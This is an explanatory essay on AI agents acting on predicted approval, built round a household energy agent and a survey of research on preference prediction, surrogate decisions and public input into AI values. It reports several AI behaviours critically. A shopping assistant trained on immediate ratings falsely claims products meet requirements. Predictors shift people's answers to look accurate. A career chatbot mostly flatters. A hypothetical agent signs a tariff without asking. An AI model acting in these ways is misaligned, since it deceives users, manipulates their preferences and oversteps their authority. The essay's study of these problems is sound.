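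The company could then take the households that switched, show them every message the agent had sent them over the six months, and see how many change their answer. This would be hard to do for a decision like Daniel's about his mother, because nobody could randomly assign people to such a decision.

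## Predicting what a person will approve

A company that wants its agent to act on predicted approval can test the predictions before relying on them. For midnight charging, the test could go like this:

1. Collect evidence about each household, such as its bills, its messages to the agent and any instructions it has typed.
2. Build a predictor from the evidence. It could be a simple rule, a statistical model fitted to other households' answers, or a language model told to answer as Ruth would.
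3. Write down the exact question, who will answer it and on what date. "Are you glad of the new tariff?" and "Do you mind that the agent signed without asking?" need separate predictions, because in the spring Ruth says yes to both.
4. Seal the predictions so that neither the households nor the agent can see them. Then make the switch, put the question to everyone on the chosen date, and compare.

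A company that left the date open could wait until people had got used to the tariff and then declare the test a success. Showing households the predictions might influence their answers.

Researchers have mostly tested predictions of survey answers, choices between options or treatment preferences. These are easier to predict than approval, since a person can prefer an option without approving of someone else choosing it for them. The results still give a rough idea of how much anyone can know about a person in advance and which evidence is worth collecting.

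### Two checks on an accuracy figure

Suppose that 850 of 1,000 households approve and 150 object. A program that predicts approval for every household, without looking at any evidence, is right 85% of the time, but it misses all 150 objectors, and the purpose of the predictions was to find them. A second program predicts that 200 households will object, and 100 of them do. It correctly classifies those 100 objectors and 750 of the approvers, so its accuracy is also 85%, but it finds two-thirds of the objectors.

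Relatives who predict for patients can also be right most of the time yet miss most of the refusals. In a study reported in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and the person who would decide for each of them tried to predict the answer. These surrogates were right 96% of the time, but because 195 of the patients wanted the drug, predicting yes every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

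A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. They actually agreed in 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, raw agreement averaged 76.5%, but kappa never exceeded 0.18.

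The other check is how consistently people answer. If people asked the same question twice give the same answer only 80% of the time, a predictor that agrees with them 72% of the time has reached nine-tenths of that benchmark (0.72 / 0.80). This seems fairer than expecting 100% agreement.

However, a predictor can exceed the benchmark. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *q* each time, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers then match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If that comes to 80%, *q* is about 0.89, so a predictor that always named her usual answer would be right about 89% of the time, which is 111% of the benchmark. It would score higher because its prediction stays the same and only her answer can vary, whereas both answers can vary when she is compared with herself.

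### Interviews, surveys and similar people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison of different kinds of evidence. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model different evidence about each person, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer 150 of the survey's questions as that person would.

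| Evidence | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency (79.5%) | Progress from the commonest answer to that consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: always give the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
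| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The last two columns show why both checks are necessary. Dividing by people's consistency makes a predictor that has no information about anyone look 75% accurate. An earlier version of the study became well known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was also divided by people's consistency, so it was not the proportion of answers the model got right.

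Demographic facts added almost nothing. The answers of a model that had only those facts matched the person's 61% of the time, but they matched those of a model with no information about anyone 75% of the time, so it mostly gave its standard answer. Fell's household preference agents, AI systems set up to answer as particular people would, were also rather uniform. Interviews helped much more, and they needn't be long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

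Other people's answers to the same question also help. A statistical model that learned how other participants' answers were correlated reached 72.6% without any interviews, about the same as the language model with both kinds of personal evidence. A company could therefore learn a lot about a common decision like a tariff by asking a few hundred households, but it couldn't do that for a decision nobody else had faced.

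None of this evidence helped to predict what people did with money. The participants played five games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. However much information the language model had about them, its predictions were no better than guessing the average choice, and they tended to overstate how much people would favour their own earnings. A shopping agent with detailed information about Ruth's opinions may therefore still fail to predict how she would trade £165 against Daniel's convenience.

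### Written instructions against past choices

Ruth's agent has a year of charging records and one typed instruction to keep the bills low. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which kind of evidence better predicts a person's decisions. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. One copy of the agent received the person's choices and another received the instructions. Each then predicted the person's decisions on 13 new pairs.

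The agent was right 74% of the time with the past choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the more difficult pairs.

People's preferences could be put into words. When a language model wrote the instructions after seeing a person's choices, the agent that followed them scored 73%. The instructions people wrote themselves were less useful, and averaged 239 characters to the model's 1,546. Participants were also poor judges of which kind of evidence worked better for them. Past choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

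The experiment favoured past choices as evidence, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Ruth has never had to choose between a full battery and a cheaper one, so her records contain no such choice. Unlike records, instructions can also be orders. If Ruth types "ask me before signing anything", an agent that treats this as weak evidence about her preferences has misunderstood her. The choice of language model may affect how often an agent follows instructions. When the two kinds of evidence pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both kinds followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Anthropic's Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

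### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who follow what their constituents say they want, and trustees, who judge what would be best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role to the voters of Bristol in 1774. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles for 100 invented American voters. The model predicted how each person would vote on a policy when acting as a delegate, and estimated how well a yes or no vote would serve the person's interests when acting as a trustee.

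In one version of the trustee, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods. A formula then added up the scores, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting how much the future counts:

U(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅.

Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the next five, while a no vote scores 50 in all six. If α is 0, only the first period counts and the trustee votes no. If α is 1, the trustee votes yes, because yes totals 340 and no totals 300. The trustee switches from no to yes when α rises above about 0.51, so whoever sets α can decide the vote.

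Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default opinion, given without any information about a voter. On policies that divide experts, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it was a delegate and 83% when it was a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. Across the four models, moving from delegate to trustee raised the match for invented Republican voters from 19% to 62% and lowered it slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. The models' defaults leaned liberal, so the trustee often treated policies that conservatives opposed as being in their long-term interest.

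On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and limits on carbon emissions, trustees moved towards the experts' views. This is little reason to prefer trustees, because every model's default already agreed with the experts on all these policies, and a model that ignored the voter completely would have agreed with them too. The voters were also invented, so nobody can check whether real people in their position would have voted as the delegate predicted, or whether the trustee would have left them better off or more satisfied.

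An agent that predicts what Ruth would want on reflection acts as a trustee, and it may fill gaps in its knowledge of her with its default opinions. Its developer could test for this by repeating each prediction without any information about the user. If removing that information hardly changes the answers across thousands of users who have said quite different things, the predictions probably reflect the model more than the users.

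### Ratings after simulated consequences

Companies often train language models on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give these ratings right after the conversation, when they can only guess how things will turn out. The model can therefore earn a good rating by raising their hopes.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive when training a shopping assistant. After each training conversation, another language model simulated what the customer bought and whether it met their needs, and a simulated customer then rated the assistant. The simulation must not rely on the assistant's claims about the product, or the assistant could improve its rating by misleading the simulator as well.

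In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said two of them did, while one trained on ratings given after simulated consequences said none did. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 real people. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

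| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, shown by returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants, even though one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

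This is good evidence that people's approval is a better guide once they know what happened. The method worked partly because the experimenters set each customer's requirement and kept it the same, so the only thing left to learn was a fact about the product. If a hard winter were simulated before Ruth rated the agent's advice, the agent would gain nothing by hiding the frost. But if the simulation continued into the spring, the simulated Ruth would have got used to midnight charging. Training on her ratings could then reward the agent for choosing whatever people get used to.

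### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot make an important decision when doctors need one. If the patient hasn't left instructions, a relative usually tries to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Researchers have tested how well relatives predict a patient's treatment choices by giving both the same imaginary scenarios. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies of 2,595 pairs, in which relatives and other surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they were right more often in scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than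 in those about dementia (58%). In a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median accuracy was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had talked to them about treatment. However, the later review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

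They then compared the surrogates with a simple rule that applies the same way to every patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, were right 78.4% of the time.

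However, the rule is wrong about people who disagree with the majority. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that everyone in that position would refuse, so it can never identify a patient who would want to be kept alive.

The proposed remedy was a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to find out how preferences vary with age, religion and other characteristics, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this treats a patient as an example of people like them. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether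 this would work.

Some objections would remain even if the predictor were perfectly accurate. One is that respecting a patient means deciding for reasons she would recognise as hers, and a correlation between her postcode and her wishes isn't such a reason. Another is that she may care how others work out what she wants, and might prefer her sister's mistaken judgement to a computer's correct one. Funer and Hempeler add that when a patient writes a directive, she not only gives good evidence of her preference but also makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out. No prediction can decide or give that authority for her.

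Earp and colleagues have since agreed that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They place prediction in an existing order of priority, in which doctors should follow what the patient has decided if they can find out, and otherwise what she would probably have wanted. They should ask what would be best for a reasonable person only if nobody can tell what she would have wanted. This seems a good reply for an unconscious patient without a directive, but it wouldn't justify using a predictor on Ruth, who can still decide for herself.

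Marchegiani (2026) also objects, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, that the personalised version adds nothing useful. If the patient's messages reveal what she wanted, doctors and relatives should read those messages, taking into account when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will fall back on patterns from the general population while imitating her voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word.

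The search tool is attractive because relatives could see the evidence. But Marchegiani's argument leaves out evidence that is relevant to a question without stating the answer. In Park's study, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and evidence from which the model could infer answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who said she was a full-time student probably didn't have a supervisor at work. Marchegiani could correctly reply that such an inference relies on what is true of students in general, but relatives reason like this all the time.

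She also doubts that a personalised model could be very accurate, because the simulations in Park's study got only 84% of preferences right even when given the interview. That figure appears to be relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the proportion of correct answers was lower, which strengthens her point.

Surrogates seem to see a predictor as an aid. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but surrogates thought they should decide how to use the result. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

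### Predictions that change the answer

A different objection applies to predictors built with machine learning. Training rewards a model for being accurate, regardless of how it becomes accurate. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* explains that a prediction can become more accurate either because the model changes to fit the facts or because the facts change to fit the prediction. A weather model can't make it rain, but a music service that predicts someone will like a song plays it to them more often, and people tend to grow fond of what they hear often.

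It would plainly be wrong for a doctor to show a patient gruesome pictures of surgery to make her want the radiotherapy a computer had predicted she would prefer. Sharadin accepts that predictions will sometimes influence patients by accident, since being told that you prefer something can make you prefer it. He is concerned about models that have an incentive to influence patients. He knows of no reliable way to show that a model lacks this incentive, and he thinks research involving patients should wait until there is a way to do so.

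How serious this is depends on how the developers train the model. If they train it once, on answers people gave before it existed, influencing people can't improve its accuracy. The incentive appears when they retrain it, or choose between versions, using answers from people who have seen its predictions. Suppose 60% of households would approve of a tariff without any message, and 70% would after reading "you'll love this". A version that predicts approval for everyone will be right 70% of the time if it displays the message and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The developers would keep the version that displays the message, although its extra accuracy comes entirely from changing people's answers.

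A small study suggests this could easily happen with values. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with an AI companion for a month. The system then inferred their values from the conversations, and the researchers compared its scores with the participants' own scores on a standard questionnaire. The correlation was about 0.58, and 63.6% of the inferred scores were within a point of the person's own. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, two scores chosen at random would be that close 44% of the time.

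When 20 participants saw the two sets of scores, five preferred the AI's. Some had good reasons. One realised that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that she always chose answers near the middle. But others found the system's explanations so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, and several noticed themselves doing it. If Yun and colleagues had given out the questionnaire after showing people the AI's scores, they would probably have measured closer agreement, but they could not have told how much of it came from correcting mistakes and how much from persuasion.

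### Noise and changes of mind

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many years of life a transplant would give them, how much they used to drink and how many dependent children they had. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to the repeated choices changed between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Answers changed most when the considerations were closely balanced.

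The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see which features of the patients that person seemed to care about. These models agreed less with one another the further apart the sessions were, though the trend was modest. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, predictors trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time.

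A change of answer can be noise. Someone who is tired or hurrying may pick the other patient for no reason they would stand by, and a predictor should then predict their usual answer. But a change can also be an improvement. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether they were getting bored or had learned through practice what mattered to them.

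Suppose the agent has asked Ruth 12 times whether it may delay charging, and she said yes nine times and then no three times. If the refusals are noise, the best estimate is that she will say yes three times in four. If she has changed her mind, the best prediction is no. More answers would eventually help the agent tell which is true, but by then it might have signed a one-year contract.

Doctors face this problem with patients they cannot ask. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even an accurate record of what someone wanted last year may be out of date. But the agent could ask Ruth why she has started saying no. If she says that Daniel's mother has got worse, the nine earlier answers no longer matter much.

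## Involving people in forming the values

People who help form the values a system acts on may add four things: information, better-considered preferences, authorship, and authority over other people. Ruth adds information, for example, if she tells the agent that she has started refusing because Daniel's mother is worse, a fact missing from its records. We can see which of the four depend on people actually taking part by imagining a perfect predictor that knows exactly what Ruth and Daniel would say in any conversation they might have.

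Real agents, unlike a perfect predictor, don't already know everything the couple could tell them, and people often mention things that nobody would have thought to ask about. In Fell's interviews about household energy agents, one woman said she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. A man said that advice to turn his heating down could be a problem because of a health issue.

Talking can also change what people want. After talking with Daniel for half an hour, Ruth might decide that she cares about reaching his mother quickly and doesn't mind about the battery on other nights. A perfect predictor could report that conclusion without the conversation taking place, provided the order in which the facts came up wouldn't have changed it. But Ruth would still hold her old view and wouldn't understand why the car was at 40%.

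The political scientist James Fishkin introduced deliberative polls, which apply this idea to the public. Researchers question a representative sample of people, give them information and time to argue in small groups, and then question them again. The result is supposed to show what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that this is a claim about a hypothetical public. If a perfect predictor supplied the published result instead, only the participants would therefore lose anything, since the millions of people who weren't in the room wouldn't have thought about the issue either way.

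Prediction can't supply authorship, because authorship is a matter of sovereignty. Suppose the couple write their own rule to fill the car by bedtime whenever Daniel's mother has had a bad week and to keep to 40% otherwise. A perfect predictor could produce the same rule word for word, and they might be delighted with it, but they wouldn't have made it. How much that matters is partly up to them. One of Fell's participants said she couldn't get her head around energy tariffs and would happily let AI find the best one. If someone like her hands over the job, she has still made that decision herself.

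The hardest case is a rule that binds people outside the household. Suppose Ruth's home and six others share an old cable, and all seven agents start charging the households' cars at midnight, when the price falls. The cable can't carry that much power. The cars could all charge more slowly, the households could take turns, or some could pay to go first. A perfect predictor could identify which neighbours would object to each rule, but people disagree about whether that knowledge could entitle anyone to impose one.

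### Who should set rules for people who disagree

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. The paper suggests that a personal assistant should admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people.

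The usual alternative is to add up everyone's preferences and do whatever gets the highest total. That requires a common scale for comparing Daniel's worry about his mother exactly with a neighbour's saving of £50. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on one. They also think that no company has much incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially, and that a company that tried would concentrate a great deal of power. People who disagree about what is good can still agree on a standard, because each gains from the others keeping to it. Some people's preferences may also deserve more than equal weight. For example, writers might be entitled to veto an AI system that copies published stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

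This is a reasonable argument for negotiation rather than adding up preferences, but experts could also set the standards. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting the affected people decide with deferring to experts or moral theories.

One argument for letting people decide is that they will get better results, since they know their own interests and large groups can be good judges. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct option, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Voters who have all read the same advertisement also aren't independent. Experts could get the same benefit from numbers by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and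 people disagree about whether there is one.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument about coercion, which needs four claims:

1. The standards built into an AI system can coerce its users.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the standards to experts could not solve the problem.

Steingrüber and Baum raise difficulties for all four. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, for instance, its user can go to a shop or use another assistant, so nobody has been coerced. That would change if people could hardly shop without that assistant. Experts could therefore prevent coercion without a vote, by making sure that people always have several differently designed systems to choose from. They could also try to justify their standards by weighing rival moral theories according to how likely each is to be true. A democratic procedure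 also has rules of its own, which somebody may reasonably reject, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate anything. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgement and public input may work best, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

The point about alternatives seems right, and it gives the neighbours an unusually strong claim to a say. They have only one cable, so anyone who dislikes the charging rule has no alternative, whereas a user who dislikes a chatbot's manners can usually switch to another.

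In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this would duplicate the work of existing institutions, and that participation takes time and money in ways that create new injustices. He also thinks that the public can overlook moral problems, and that wider participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions.

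This is a good objection to holding a residents' meeting about every cable, because an electricity network's operator and regulator already answer to the public in some way. The objection is weaker where no public body has decided anything, as with many of the rules companies write for their own chatbots.

### Agreements that nobody has made

Since negotiation is slow, an AI system could try to work out what people would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, partly because actual agreements never cover every case. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea, proposing that an AI system approximate the agreement the parties would reach, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. The system might follow a familiar rule in an ordinary case, and simulate the bargaining only when the case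 is unusual and the stakes are high.

Suppose the seven households have agreed to take turns, with priority for anyone who may need to reach a sick relative. One night a neighbour has to be at a dialysis clinic by six. If the agents infer that he should go first, they are interpreting an existing agreement, and the neighbours can correct them in the morning.

If the households have never agreed to anything, the agents have to invent much more. What people will accept in a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. A household that is home by four has little reason to give anything up if the fallback is that whoever plugs in first charges first, but everyone has a reason to compromise if the fallback is that nobody charges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a fair agreement may need a fair starting position, so whoever programs the simulation has to decide what is fair before anyone has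 bargained.

Knowing everyone's preferences perfectly wouldn't settle the matter either. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters, which could be the seven households:

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Charge slowly | Take turns | Pay to go first |
| 2 | Take turns | Pay to go first | Charge slowly |
| 1 | Pay to go first | Take turns | Charge slowly |

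Four of the seven households rank charging slowly first, so it wins if only first choices count. But if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, taking turns wins by nine points to eight. Both ways of counting are defensible, and the predictor can't find out which is correct by predicting the households' rankings more accurately.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a group has no will independent of the procedure used to find it. They want AI-made summaries of public opinion to help people understand one another, but oppose using them to make binding decisions. If a system's operators could claim that it expresses exactly what the people want, they could silence opponents in the name of a will the opponents supposedly share. Ordinary representatives can't credibly claim to speak for the people so exactly, which leaves room to challenge them.

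Some systems combine prediction with voting. Revel and Pénigaud describe the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. People write down their opinions on an issue, and a language model drafts possible group statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings to pick the best four, which the participants then rank. They write criticisms of the winner, and the process runs again. Using predictions spares people the tedium of narrowing down the drafts, but they can't vote for a draft that the predictions have wrongly eliminated.

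### Representatives who act on later approval

Elected politicians have long acted on predictions of approval. In "Rethinking Representation" (2003), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge contrasts traditional representation, in which politicians make promises at one election and ought to keep them, with anticipatory representation, in which they act on what they think voters will approve of at the next election. They may do something unpopular now if they expect voters to approve of it by then.

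Representatives also have several years to change voters' minds. Mansbridge therefore thinks we should judge anticipatory representation largely by how well representatives and voters communicate between elections. It works well if representatives give voters good reasons and learn from what voters tell them, and badly if they manipulate voters into approving.

A household agent whose maker hopes Ruth will renew her subscription is in a similar position. By Mansbridge's standard, Ruth's approval in the spring would count for more if the agent had told her about the frost, listened to her complaint about the signature and changed how it acted. It would count for less if she had received six months of cheerful messages about savings.

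Comparing the agent to a politician makes the agent look better than it is in two ways. A politician's opponents and the press have strong reasons to tell voters what went wrong, whereas Ruth may hear about her tariff only from the agent. A politician who acts on predicted approval also already has authority from an election, and the prediction only guides how they use it. The agent has similar authority if Ruth has authorised it to manage her tariff, but not if it has only predicted that she would approve.

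### A chatbot's constitution with public input

The best-known attempt to involve the public in setting an AI system's values began in 2023. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model partly on its own judgements of which answers best fit a written list of principles, the constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that a small number of developers were choosing the values, with little opportunity for public input. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public choose the values.

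About 1,000 American adults took part, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The organisers wanted them to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, on average fewer than 40 each.

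The organisers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped similar ones and rewrote them as principles. Four of the researchers did this step, according to a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The organisers trained a model on these principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks.

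This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public controlled what the model did. A principle could be voted into the constitution and have almost no effect on the model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment but points out that principles chosen by most of the participants would govern everyone. Polis can reduce this problem by looking for statements that appeal to people who usually vote differently, but this can mean choosing a statement with less support overall. Revel and Pénigaud imagine one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support, and another that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support. A method that ranks each statement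 by its support in the party that likes it less picks the second. If the parties are the same size, the second statement has 32.5% support overall, compared with 45% for the first.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists other experiments from the same year, including one with OpenAI to rank the AI risks that most worried Americans, and one with Taiwan's digital ministry. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) divided the work differently, with the public choosing general objectives for how a model should respond to questions about mental health and experts writing the detailed rules. That is close to the mixture that Steingrüber and Baum favour.

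Companies have treated public input as advice, and its effect on their products has been modest. Anthropic's 2024 report on its Claude 3 models mentions one principle, on disability rights, that came from the public project. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

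### Twelve people and their energy agents

Fell tested participation on a smaller scale, by helping people design agents that would represent them. In October 2025 he surveyed 112 people in the UK through an online panel. He invited 36 of them to take part, chosen to vary in age and experience of AI, and 12 completed the study.

Each participant answered questions about their values, personality, home and finances. The language model GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of the person. In an online interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description and added to it. Participants often toned it down. For example, GPT-5 had described one as environmentally responsible, but he said that whether he really was "is another matter".

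They then tested the agent. The participant answered a question aloud, such as whether suppliers should be allowed to offer a third off the bill to people who accept limits on their power use between four and seven on winter weekdays. The agent answered the same question, and the participant compared the two answers. If they differed too much, the model used the participant's comments to revise the description and, if there was time, the agent tried again.

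Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents five new scenarios to answer separately, some agents took the same side as their participant every time, and at least one almost never did.

One scenario was a plan to slow the charging of all electric cars by a quarter when there is little wind or sun. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the person opposed it. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, as Ruth does, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general principles. The agents never chose "neither", although some of the people did.

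The agents did best on questions where most people gave the same answer, which is where a description of the individual matters least. The participants couldn't have noticed this, since each saw only one agent.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why it produced so much confidence. The participants had mostly seen their agents give good answers, because the bad answers were revised during the interview. People tend to value things they have helped to make, and to accept vague, pleasant descriptions as specific to them. They may also prefer an answer that makes them look kind. One participant thought discounted tariffs for poorer households should vary by time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. When the agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they use power, the participant said it had "very,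 very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

In that case, the agent and the person came to agree because the person changed their view. The change may have been an improvement, since people often have no firm views on energy policy and the agent had made a fair point. But it means a participant's satisfaction can't show whether the agent learned their view or gave it to them.

Twelve people are far too few to show how common any of this is. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 95%. Fell used only one model. People's answers to unfamiliar questions can also change from week to week, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused the high ratings. It does show that people can be very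 satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them, which is enough reason to test agents on decisions that weren't part of the design process. Fell suggests restricting an agent to the kinds of decision on which it has done well.

### A conversation that left people less sure

Conversation with an AI system doesn't always lead to better-considered preferences either. In 2025, Soh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which young adults in the United States spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly identical questions in an online journal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports the results and analyses the conversations.

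The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. In both formats, daily surveys suggested that the programme was helping. But by the end, people in the national sample who had used the agent were slightly less settled than those who had kept a journal.

| Outcome | Agent compared with journal (standardised difference) |
|---|---|
| Exploring a choice in depth | −0.08 |
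| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Doubt about one's career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about one's career | +0.06 |
| Exploring a wide range of careers, a month later | +0.13 |

These differences are small, and some may be good. A person considering more careers could be avoiding a mistake. But the programme was meant to help people explore and commit, and a simple form was slightly better at helping them commit. Effort doesn't explain the gap, since both groups wrote about 1,400 words.

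Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 messages in the conversations, mostly with language models they had checked against human coders. The agent had instructions not to approve of everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions, but in the national sample it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%. The amount of praise didn't predict how people fared.

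Participants whom the agent asked to decide more often ended up with more doubt about their careers, even after allowing for their doubt at the start. An increase of one standard deviation in requests was associated with an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in doubt. The journal contained one request for each decision, but the agent usually asked again if someone avoided choosing. About half of these second requests produced a commitment, and people expressed those commitments less firmly than other commitments.

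This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the smaller student sample didn't clearly confirm it. The researchers also didn't assign the requests at random, so undecided people would get more of them and might have grown more doubtful anyway. Nepal and colleagues call pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, but they don't call it a proven cause.

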